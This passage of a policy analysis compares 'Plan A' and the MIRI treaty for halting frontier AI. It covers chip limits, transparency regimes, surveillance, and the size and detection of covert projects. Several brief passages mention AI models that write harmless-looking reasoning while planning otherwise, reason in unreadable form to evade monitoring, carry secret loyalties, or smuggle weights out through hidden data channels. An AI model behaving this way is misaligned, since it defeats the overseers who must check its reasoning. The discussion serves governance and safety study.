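If ideas are so hard to police, governments might do better to concentrate on chips. One contributor to the scenario favours what they call Plan A*, in which governments would let algorithms advance but severely restrict the supply of chips. They think this would often gain 15 to 30 years. One of Plan A's authors counts this variant among about five plans that can compete with the original.

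At recent rates, more chips and better methods together increase effective compute about tenfold each year. If the number of chips stayed fixed while methods kept improving threefold a year, AI would take roughly twice as long to reach a given level. Doubling a few years does not give 15 or 30, so the estimate must assume that a shortage of chips would also slow the research. It probably would, because researchers need chips to test ideas. Another commenter guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

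Plan A* would avoid most of the trouble in the Indian story and leave less compute for a race if the deal failed. But developers would have fewer chips to spare for safety. Covert projects would also benefit from better methods and compete against less registered compute.

#### Dismantling the supply chain

The commenter who wrote the Indian story would go further and have the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines, and break up the teams that know how to build them. The commenter estimates that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, and could use that time to negotiate a new deal.

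China's experience suggests that this estimate is reasonable. According to another commenter, China has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced lithography machine since about 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in China had finished a prototype, and that the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Meeting that target would mean the work had taken about nine years, even with experienced engineers and a functioning chip industry. But countries that once had the whole industry might rebuild it faster, especially if they kept the designs.

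One of the scenario's authors thinks dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries mainly about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would be tiny compared with the registered data centres under Plan A, but it could gain a decisive advantage in a world without advanced chips. By 2040 it might have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while governments were still debating how to restart.

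The commenter replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not want a covert project, and put the chance that spies would find one at over 70%. Such a project's chips might wear out after about five years, and it could not buy replacements. It would also have no large robot industry or drone army to take over, whereas under Plan A it might. These are good answers, though the first assumes that governments would stay frightened for decades.

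Dismantling would also be expensive. The commenter accepts that it would crash stock markets, but guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large. Another participant objects that dismantling would give up most of the benefit of a deal, because there would be no more capable AI to help with safety research.

### What a long halt would achieve

Whether that loss matters depends on what people would do with the extra time. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They prefer a treaty that can last for decades because governments could shorten it. One of Plan A's defenders agrees that the world might need decades, but thinks the draft sometimes reads as if this were certain.

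The author who gave the 95% estimate warns that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run could leave the world worse off. Governments might use up the public's willingness to accept restrictions and have gained nothing from it by the time more dangerous AI arrives. The author still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry is more hopeful about waiting, because Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926. If the United States and China were on as good terms in 2126 as France and Germany are now, they could restart AI development much more safely. Others would use the time to make people intelligent enough, perhaps through genetics, to solve alignment themselves. Kokotajlo thinks this would take at least 40 years to affect most people, and points out that many of those now racing to build superintelligence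 are already highly intelligent.

All these hopes depend on the agreement lasting. The Plan A team estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If the risk stayed the same, only one agreement in eight would last 30 years. Institutions might improve over that time, but most agreements would fail before the benefits arrived. Dismantling the chip industry would help, because a collapse would no longer lead straight back to a race.

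### The dispute over an exit

Scher and colleagues give possible conditions for ending the halt in the MIRI agreement, though defenders of Plan A complain that it has no exit plan. These conditions include a record of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

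The main complaint is that the treaty would slow the research needed to meet these conditions. A supporter of a shutdown answered that safety researchers who needed more compute could ask the treaty's governing body for it, and that the body could relax the limits once developers produced convincing safety cases (detailed arguments that a system will not cause serious harm). The supporter thought it would be a mistake to specify more now, since later decision-makers will know more. The Plan A defender replied that once the body started approving AI development, the world would more or less be following Plan A.

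The two sides are therefore closer than the complaint suggests, but they disagree about what evidence should be enough to let AI advance. Plan A's defenders would accept evidence that people could control the next system even if it were misaligned. MIRI wants researchers to know how to align superintelligence before anyone moves towards it, which could take far longer.

Plan A does not guarantee an end to the pause either, since the pause at expert level can continue indefinitely if researchers fail to solve alignment. If the halt became permanent, the MIRI agreement would leave the world with roughly the models it had at the signing, while Plan A would leave it with millions of expert-level systems throughout the economy that people would have to keep under control for as long as the halt lasted.

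## What becomes public, what governments can see, and who gains power

Governments can set a sensible pace only if they know what researchers are doing, but AI companies now keep most of their research secret. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would both see the research, but they would have to decide how much to show everyone else.

In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named buying time as the plan's first principle and total research transparency as its second. The AI Futures Project also considered two regimes with more secrecy, filtered transparency and algorithmic security. All three would keep model weights secure and let the public go on using leading models.

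### Three regimes

Under total research transparency, companies would do their research in data centres that both governments monitor. Anyone could ask to see the code, the experiments and the written reasoning of the AI systems that help with the research. Model weights, some training data and a few technical settings would go into a sealed database that nobody could read, not even the company's staff. Members of the public could rent chips in the same data centres and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

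To protect the weights, data leaving the research data centres would be limited to about one megabyte per second. People would bid for this bandwidth at auction, and everything they took out would be copied to a free public database. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take only 12 days at that speed, so the limit would not be enough by itself. But a thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research results that anyone could examine. If 1% of the traffic could carry hidden data, the theft would take about three years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement complains that nobody is working out how much hidden data such channels could carry, although the problem looks solvable.

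Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded boundary with auditors from both countries. Finished models would go out to the data centres that serve customers. The auditors' reports would go out only after both governments had approved them and perhaps removed some passages. Leaks would come mainly through the researchers, who could go home having memorised many of the important ideas.

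Algorithmic security would keep the researchers and auditors inside for long periods, with almost no outside contact. They might send out little more than an occasional yes or no. Governments would have to trust the auditors' judgement without seeing the evidence.

The MIRI agreement would reduce the amount of research and keep more of it secret. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for its research restrictions. Under that act, some nuclear knowledge is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it. The treaty's Technical Body could test new models and share summaries of the results, but the details would stay secret unless the body's head decided that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Outside scientists would therefore struggle to judge whether the limits on training were too strict or too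 loose.

### What auditors can learn today

Some of the best evidence for openness comes from an attempt by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to assess AI companies without it. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and spent several months on the report, explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk.

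METR could ask the four companies whether their models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four said no. But it could not ask them to describe their training in detail, which might have revealed dangers nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove anything. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the material. In a separate exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses inside a company and could not tell even his manager how it was going. Once the report team could talk to more people, those people raised many points the team had not considered.

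Under total research transparency, outside scientists could investigate anything that looked strange and discuss it with anyone. Cotra thinks this would also make vague rules enforceable. For example, many AI companies say they try not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, since a model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while planning something else. It is hard to say how much is too much, but if the training were public, researchers at rival companies could point out a clear violation.

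Filtered transparency would solve part of Cotra's problem, because auditors inside the boundary could read the code and ask open-ended questions. But they would be a small group that could not consult widely, and METR's experience suggests that such a group would miss things.

Cotra concedes that total research transparency is "a very tall order", because it would essentially wipe out some of the world's most valuable company secrets and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead comes from chips, and Plan A would probably reduce that too. She expects governments will have to settle for independent audits, and she especially favors placing assessors inside the companies.

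This concession makes the deal harder to sign, because the United States already has less to gain from a tie than China does. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose total research transparency. Companies might also have a legal claim to compensation. One Plan A author suggests a compromise in which companies would have to publish their methods but could patent them for a time.

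### How openness changes incentives

The team also argues that openness would change the kinds of research that companies want to do. Suppose a company is considering AI that reasons in unreadable strings of numbers. Under filtered transparency, the company might hope to keep the method to itself, so it would have a reason to develop the method and then persuade regulators that it was harmless. Under total transparency, rivals would copy the method immediately, so the company would gain little from making its own AI harder to monitor.

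Safety research has the same problem because rivals could copy that too, so the team would pay companies to do it. Another possibility is to let a company that invents a safety method deploy more capable models than its rivals for a while.

The team also worries that companies would avoid research that made them look bad. For example, a test that catches a model lying is useful to regulators but embarrassing for the developer. The developer could not hide the result under total transparency, while filtered transparency would show the result to fewer people. Public funding for outside researchers would help, since they could rent chips in the research data centres and run such tests themselves.

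Another commenter on the announcement points out that companies would look for research that others could not use, such as methods that work only with their own private data. Plan A would allow this, because it keeps some training data secret. The Indian company in the story about regulators gained its advantage from a dataset, so even total research transparency might not reveal what it had done.

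### How much would leak

A covert project can read anything the public can. The AI Futures Project estimates that 67% of progress in methods and data would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The team calls these estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts.

One of Plan A's authors combined them with estimates of how much would leak through stolen model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the compute that went into training it. If half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute, the share that leaks is

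0.5 × (share of methods and data leaked) + 0.5 × (share of weights leaked)

For total research transparency, this is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. The author also estimated how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world:

| Regime | Methods and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress leaked | Safety information available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
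| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The published version of this table labels the first column of percentages as the share "defended", but the arithmetic works only if it is the share leaked. If it were the share defended, algorithmic security, the strictest regime, would leak 43% of progress, more than either of the other regimes.

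On these estimates, moving from total to filtered transparency would keep another 14% of progress away from covert projects, but the public would lose more than half of the safety information. The team thinks this would be a bad trade because it worries more about poor regulation than about covert projects. What a covert project could do with the leaks depends on how many chips it has.

The result also depends on the assumption that methods and compute contribute equally to progress. Plan A aims for most progress to come from compute. If compute supplied 80% of progress, about 21% would leak under total research transparency. If regulators failed to hold back better methods and these supplied 80%, about 56% would leak. Openness is therefore much safer if the plan also succeeds in slowing algorithmic progress.

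The figure for weights is probably best read as a probability, because a thief who copied the leading model would have all of it rather than a tenth. A covert project might therefore get much less than 38% of the progress, or much more.

Governments that started with secrecy could publish more later, but they could not take back a method once it was public. One commenter on the announcement argues for starting with a plan that governments could still change. Another worries that new methods could make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and people could run them on computers outside the registered data centres.

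### The case for keeping research secret

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes that governments restrict who may learn about advanced AI methods, which is almost the opposite of total research transparency. The reader expects that researchers who communicate freely will discover a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. Under the proposal, researchers would need security clearances and would sign papers acknowledging that spreading this knowledge is a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would work in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones.

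The reader cites American restrictions on radar and nuclear research, which have lasted for decades. Those were meant to keep knowledge from foreign powers, whereas the new restrictions would be meant to slow the whole field, since researchers build on one another's discoveries. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their success on it.

Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would also restrict free speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. He was open to the idea if there was enough political will and a way to reduce these drawbacks.

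Lukas Finnveden, another participant, asked what would happen if the restricted researchers found a very efficient method. The American and Chinese governments would both know the method, and each could secretly run a superintelligence on a small number of chips. Both would have to refrain from doing so, even though neither could check whether the other had. The reader answered that the main purpose was delay, and gave a 95% chance that humanity would die out within three years of such a discovery, even if the two governments kept it to themselves.

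Secrecy might therefore delay the discovery, but it would do little to help the world survive it. The delay would be more useful under the MIRI agreement, which tries to stop the research, than under Plan A, where thousands of researchers would continue to improve AI and fewer outsiders could check their work. MIRI also cites a centre that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. A similar centre could help AI researchers whose field had closed.

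### Private conversations with AI

The inspections affect ordinary users as well as researchers with secrets to protect, because inspectors might need records of what passes through the data centres so they can check it later.

Even without a treaty, privacy makes some kinds of AI misuse harder to detect. Some AI companies now offer business customers zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or its models' answers after processing a request. OpenAI adds that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for these customers look at each interaction separately. It has previewed a system meant to look across interactions while still keeping its promise.

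Plan A would permit zero data retention, but only for models some way behind the leading ones. It would also limit the number of chips that could offer each level of privacy:

| Privacy guarantee | Worldwide limit (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million |
| No guarantee | 100 billion |

Probabilistic retention presumably means the operator keeps a randomly chosen share of conversations. If the world reached all three limits, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy and about one in a thousand would use probabilistic retention.

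A hundred thousand fully private chips could still handle a lot of conversation. Newer chips can each produce perhaps 10,000 tokens a second from a model such as DeepSeek's R1. If an H100 managed a quarter of that, the private chips could produce about 2,000 words a day for every person on Earth. That might be enough for people to ask a fairly weak AI about their health or marriage, but it would be far too little for AI systems that ran companies or did scientific research all day.

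For some uses, such as building robots or doing biological research relevant to engineered pandemics, Plan A would require a record of everything the AI did. Guards would physically carry these records to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

#### The surveillance objection

1a3orn, the critic who called Plan A half of a deal, finds this alarming. If the whole economy runs on AI, a government that can read what passes through the data centres can read almost everything, including business plans, engineering designs and the strategies of opposition candidates. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government access to every file on everyone's computer.

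1a3orn also complains that nothing would enforce the privacy promises, and calls them "a hope, which is not a plan". Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the two governments from leaving the deal, but either could abandon zero data retention and keep the rest of it.

How much a government could read depends partly on the verification equipment. Cankaya's design gives foreign inspectors only hashes, which would protect Americans from Chinese inspectors, but the US government could still order an American company to hand over the readable data. Regular memory wipes and limits on the links between racks would be better for privacy, because neither requires anyone to store conversations.

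Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse if there were no deal, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He thought Plan S was the only plan with a serious case for being less dangerous in this respect. He also said Plan A would still work if it allowed much more zero data retention and dropped its ban on new open-weight models.

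Another participant in that discussion pointed out that the US government can already, in theory, read conversations with models that run on large companies' servers. A critic answered that officials currently need a good reason to demand a company's records, or have to lie about having one. With Plan A's equipment, they could get the data without asking anybody. This difference matters even if privacy would also shrink without a deal, because a government would find it easier to abuse a system that already covered every large data centre than to build one for the purpose.

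The MIRI agreement would intrude more on researchers but less on users, who could run existing open-weight models on unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse its tracking of researchers, its monitoring of training and its concentration of chips in a few places. To reduce the danger, they suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. Plan A opposes surveillance of researchers, partly because it accepts that most methods will leak anyway.

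#### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would ban developers from releasing the weights of models more advanced than those already public. People could read how a company had trained its latest model but could use it only through a monitored data centre.

1a3orn thinks the ban would make surveillance much harder to escape. Few people run models at home, but open weights also let small companies offer private AI on servers they control. People benefit from having the option even if they rarely use it, as they do with strong encryption. If many ordinary people encrypt their messages, the government cannot treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under suspicion can start using it.

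One of Plan A's defenders accepted that banning open-weight models would be a real loss but asked whether they would remain available without a deal. 1a3orn thought the chance was "pretty low", because governments would probably ban them anyway, but saw no reason to stop opposing a ban. By the end, the two largely agreed that the ban was a bad feature of Plan A, but one that might happen even without the plan.

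When a commenter predicted that dropping the ban would lead to terrorists engineering pandemics, Kokotajlo agreed that it probably would eventually, but he hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes. Loosening the limits on zero data retention would be safer than dropping the ban, because models in registered data centres can still refuse dangerous requests and the operator can update their safeguards. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

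### Who gains power

Without an agreement, Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with some government involvement, and between one and ten people to control it. If the system obeyed them, these people could become more powerful than any government in history. Plan A expresses the same fear and argues that openness would help spread power more widely.

If companies had to publish their methods, a new competitor would mainly need money for chips. The team expects AI to become an industry like carmaking or telecommunications, with many suppliers in many countries. If one government used its country's AI for propaganda, people could perhaps ask a foreign AI instead.

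Openness would also make it harder to train an AI with a secret loyalty to its developer or to a political leader. American and Chinese monitors would record how each leading model was trained, and the public could search the records. Courts and legislators could likewise check whether a regulator had punished a company for a real danger or for its politics. Cotra thinks this openness matters especially for AI that governments and armed forces come to depend on.

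These measures would protect people better from companies than from the US and Chinese governments. Every new competitor would need chips in registered data centres, and under Plan A either government could eventually stop those chips. Even a country with many AI companies could therefore still depend on permission from both governments.

#### Would governments choose a version that keeps power for themselves?

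A commenter on 1a3orn's post argues that only Plan S can avoid concentrating power. For any Plan X that makes AI safe and spreads power, the commenter says, there is a very similar Plan X* that makes AI safe but leaves the power with the people who carry it out, and they would always prefer Plan X*. The commenter's example of a Plan X* is Plan A without zero data retention, and the commenter asks why China would agree to Plan A with zero data retention. Voters could in theory reject any politician who favoured Plan X*, but the commenter is extremely pessimistic about that.

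Kokotajlo replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that a group of several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. He agreed that advanced AI naturally concentrates power, but thought Plan A did about as well as any plan so far, except perhaps Plan S. 1a3orn doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

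The Plan X* argument is more convincing for some parts of Plan A than for others. Each government wants to see the other's research, so both have a selfish reason to keep the part of the plan that allows it. But they could inspect each other's laboratories and give the public only censored reports, which would amount to filtered transparency. The public would at least notice, because new research would stop appearing in the public database. Zero data retention is probably the easiest part of the plan to abandon, because people might never find out if a government secretly kept conversations it had promised to delete.

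One defender of Plan A suggests that some governments would have a selfish reason to protect privacy. European countries might want to use a shared European AI for state secrets without letting one another read them, so they would set up audits they could all trust. Companies could then offer ordinary customers the same protection. Since rivals could copy one another's methods, privacy would be one of the few ways left to compete. 1a3orn doubts that Europe, China or the United States values privacy enough for this to work, and would rather rely on small companies.

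The same conflict of interest could affect whether China signs. A commenter on the announcement objects that the scenario treats China as a single actor. Plan A might make the average Chinese citizen much richer, but the decision would belong to Xi and his inner circle, and the plan would reduce their power over those citizens. Another commenter replies that losing the race to the United States would be even worse for Xi and his circle. That gives them a reason to want some deal, but they could still insist on one that gave the American government, but not the Chinese public, access to Chinese research.

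## Covert projects: how large, how fast, how likely to be found

A secret project could use most of the research that Plan A would make public, but it would have to run on chips that its government had kept out of the registered data centres. To judge the danger, the AI Futures Project estimates how many chips a government could hide and how long a project with those chips and the leaked research would need to reach superintelligence. Other governments would be searching for the project throughout.

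### How many chips a government could hide

Published estimates of hidden compute run from 0.1% to 1.5% of the world total, largely because they measure different things. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. On that total, the figures are:

| Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 million | Existing chips that investigators would fail to locate |
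| 1% | 2 million | Useful compute outside large data centres |
| 0.5% | 1 million | Median estimate of what a competent Chinese project could divert |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | The covert project in the scenario |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | Unmonitored compute at the optimistic end |

The 1.5% comes from Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* and covers every chip the search misses, many of which might belong to small firms with no connection to any government. The 1% is an estimate Kokotajlo gave to 80,000 Hours for the compute in places such as start-ups' server rooms. He thinks it is too little and too scattered to be worth chasing.

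The 0.5% estimate is the most relevant to cheating. A member of the Plan A team imagined a well-run Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, while the United States enforces the plan competently. A commenter on the team's follow-up post to *Plan A* quotes the resulting 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% and a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That median is 0.5% of 300 million chips rather than 200 million, but at recent growth rates the world would reach 300 million about four months into 2029. The top of the range is close to Alexander's 1.5%, so that figure may be nearer to a worst case than to what the team expects.

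The range covers what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, so American officials might still have strong suspicions. It doesn't account for the chance that they find the project later. The team thinks a secret American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

The 0.1% is the bottom of the same range. It is also the share that would be left unverified if inspectors could verify 99.9% of the world's compute, a standard that a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes from the plan.

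Outside researchers' counts are far less precise than this. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Governments with access to company records should do much better, but they would have to cut the untraced share from about 22% to 1.5% or less.

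### Why it might take a decade

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was baffled that the scenario's covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work. If the companies kept racing, they would reach superintelligence about a year after the point where the deal stops them. The covert project can read nearly all the published research, but by the reader's account it builds AI that matches top human experts only in 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044.

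One author replied that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. Its 500,000 H100-equivalents are 0.25% of the world's 200 million. About half of the 200 million go to AI research, so the covert project has 0.5% of the compute the companies would have used for research in a race.

If the team's sixfold slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute holds over the whole 200-fold gap, the covert project would be slower by a factor of about 60 (6^2.3, since 200 is 10^2.3). A year's work would take it about 60 years, or between 18 and 120 years using the team's confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 for the sixfold figure.

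Published research shortens the wait. If better methods make the same chips g times as effective each year, the time they need to make up for an R-fold shortage of chips is

T = log R / log g

At the usual speed of algorithmic progress, g is about 3. At half that speed it is the square root of 3, or about 1.7. The table gives the number of years until hidden chips could do what all the legal research chips could do in 2029:

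| Hidden share of world compute | Shortage of chips | Usual speed | Half speed | A tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 33-fold | 3 years | 6 years | 32 years |
| 0.5% | 100-fold | 4 years | 8 years | 42 years |
| 0.25% | 200-fold | 5 years | 10 years | 48 years |
| 0.1% | 500-fold | 6 years | 11 years | 57 years |

This is much cruder than the team's model. It leaves out the covert project's own discoveries and assumes that every improvement leaks. If only about two-thirds leaked, as the team expects under total research transparency, the wait would grow from ten years to fourteen, close to the scenario's dates. For the full 1.5%, the wait would be just under ten years, slightly less than the "north of a decade" Alexander reports.

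The speed of algorithmic progress affects how soon a covert project becomes dangerous far more than the number of hidden chips does. If algorithmic progress runs at half speed, cutting the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 0.1% delays that point by only about five years. Slowing progress from half speed to a tenth delays it by decades. The commenter who told the story about the Indian AI company thought regulators could slow progress by a factor of two at most. If that is right, Plan A has roughly a decade before a covert project becomes dangerous, and even a much better search for chips would not add much time.

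The team members disagreed about covert projects, and they say in their follow-up to *Plan A* that further work could significantly improve the analysis. They are uncertain about the sixfold figure mostly because they don't know how fast software is improving now.

They also don't know whether the registered data centres could prevent the theft of model weights. A covert project that stole an expert-level model would not have to train one. In the scenario, both governments quickly become confident enough in their security to end the pause. The team says the governments should otherwise stay paused, but they would need a way to agree on whether theft was still possible. A covert project might also train its models on the answers of legal ones, which Plan A would make available worldwide. The team has proposed limits on this and wants better ways to estimate how much a project could gain from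 it.

In the scenario, governments sign the deal about a year before AI can take over programming from people. One author says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after that point, because a project could then start with AI that does much of its research.

### How governments might find one

A project the size of the one in the scenario would use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, including the rest of their servers, so 500,000 would draw 650 megawatts. If the hidden chips were ten times as efficient as H100s, which would take about five years of progress at recent rates, the project would still draw 65 megawatts.

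Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Sites that large are few enough to check individually. Researchers estimated that there were about 500 worldwide in 2023, though there must be many more now. Satellites might miss smaller data centres, which look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more ordinary buildings to check.

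Electricity records can also help, but they are less useful when a site is near its own power source. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team placed its hypothetical covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station and worked out how much power it would need. Inspectors could look for such a site by comparing what a power station should generate with what the grid receives from it.

Purchases also leave evidence, because a large data centre needs transformers, cooling plant and network equipment as well as chips. The team assumes that diversion starts a year before the deal, when inspectors have no special powers, so intelligence agencies and export-control officials would have to collect much of this evidence at the time.

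If governments controlled all new chip production, they would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would be so large and complex. Even if simpler factories became good enough, they would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

#### People who know

Small sites leave fewer physical signs, so governments would depend more on spies and whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. With 50 people, it is 5%.

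The longer a covert project takes, the more likely it is to be found. If other governments had a 10% chance of finding it each year, a fourteen-year project would have a 23% chance of staying secret throughout. At 20% a year, that chance would fall to 4%. These calculations treat the years as independent, which they are not really, since a project that survives the first few may have unusually loyal staff.

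#### Turning suspicion into proof

Satellite images and informers often produce suspicion rather than proof. Inspectors then need to visit the site at short notice, which arms control specialists call a challenge inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, six of which include such visits. But a government with something to hide can refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as itself a violation and presuming that it conceals a more serious one. The MIRI agreement would make this approach harder, because its founders apparently must approve any short-notice inspection beforehand.

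The eight proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. Two contain no method for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has looked for secret nuclear work for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of its tools. The agency compares what governments declare with what its inspectors find, and checks both against outside information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec credits the system with significant success and attributes it mainly to this cross-checking.

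The agency's record at undeclared sites is mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat gave them much wider powers. In response, the agency introduced a new kind of inspection agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places and requires governments to declare more.

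Most later discoveries began with someone outside the IAEA. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence agencies found another at Fordow, and the American, British and French leaders announced it in 2009, before it had begun enriching uranium. In 2003, Western governments seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Syria had nearly finished a secret reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007, and the IAEA had not known about it.

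North Korea is the best example of inspectors finding a problem themselves. In 1992, their chemical analysis contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. The inspectors had strong evidence of cheating but no way to stop it. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that outsiders had not located.

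For AI, the closest equivalent to the plutonium discrepancy would be a mismatch between a country's declared chips and the sales records. The other cases support spending heavily on intelligence and on protecting informers, because inspectors who visit only declared data centres would probably miss a separate covert project. However, nobody can calculate a detection rate from this history, because it omits any sites that are still undiscovered.

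A hidden data centre might be harder to confirm than a nuclear site. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, as they did at the Syrian site in 2008 after the government had cleared it. Computing leaves no such residue. But the covert project in the scenario has to operate for more than a decade, whereas a country might need only a few years at a secret enrichment plant to make material for a bomb.

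Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of information about AI, modelled on the one the IAEA updates twice a day. Detailed inventories of the hardware in each data centre would be better for spotting missing chips, but Krawec thinks they are much less feasible for now because they require an authority that can compel companies to report.

### Would cheating be worth it?

To win, a covert project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario gives the Chinese project less than a 10% chance of doing both and concludes that it would not be worth attempting.

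The conclusion doesn't follow from the 10% alone. Let s be the chance that the project succeeds, d the chance that other governments catch it, G the gain from success and L the loss from being caught. Cheating pays on average if

sG > dL

With s at 10% and d at 70%, a covert project is worth attempting if the gain is more than seven times the loss. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might easily value that dominance at more than seven times the loss from economic sanctions. Deterring it would require a much more serious penalty, such as the military strikes that the MIRI agreement allows or the loss of the country's newer data centres under Plan A, and other governments would have to be willing to impose it.

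The reader also objected that China might want to slow the United States down, so signing the deal and running a covert project would benefit it even if the project never succeeded. But China would get the same slowdown by signing and complying, without the risk of a covert project. The wish to slow the United States down is therefore a better explanation of why China would sign than of why it would cheat. The reader later suggested a more modest description of Plan A, in which the United States gives up some of its lead to gain several years of safety research, expecting China to cheat in small ways and eventually leave the deal.

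#### Whether fear would prevent cheating

Other commenters on the announcement disagree about whether governments that fear AI would start a covert project. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry thinks they probably wouldn't. Another answers that fear determines where governments set the limit on AI, but that each would still gain power by going slightly beyond it. On this view, more frightened governments would agree on a lower limit but have the same reason to break it. The first commenter replies that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when, according to game theory, they shouldn't.

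This argument from game theory is strongest for small violations. A government might secretly train a somewhat better model for its hackers or armed forces without expecting to lose control of it. But a country that secretly built superintelligence could be among the victims if it lost control of the system, and a small hidden project would have less compute and fewer outside experts to help make the system safe. Fear should therefore deter the most dangerous projects more than lesser ones, provided the leaders who authorise them understand the risk.

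#### The 20% estimate

One of Plan A's authors puts the risk from covert projects at around 20% over the first ten years. This includes cases where a project is merely on track to overtake AI development under the deal and forces the other governments to respond, perhaps by speeding up their own development. The author also thinks both sides may be unlikely to attempt a large project.

The team's central estimate is that a covert project needs more than a decade, so much of the 20% presumably reflects the chance that this estimate is wrong. The project might be larger than expected, steal a leading model or benefit from a sudden improvement in methods. The 10% in the scenario is lower partly because it applies to one project of a known size.

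### Could a breakthrough make a small cluster dangerous?

A commenter on the follow-up to *Plan A* estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that the hidden chips, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, would perform between 1.5 and 6 million times as many. If somebody found a method as efficient as the brain, the chips could run millions of human-level minds, or fewer at much higher speed.

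An author answered that this is why Plan A holds back methods and lets registered compute grow instead. The commenter then asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the forbidden methods. Only a shortage of researchers and of chips for experiments would stop it, and nobody knows how much either shortage matters for this kind of breakthrough.

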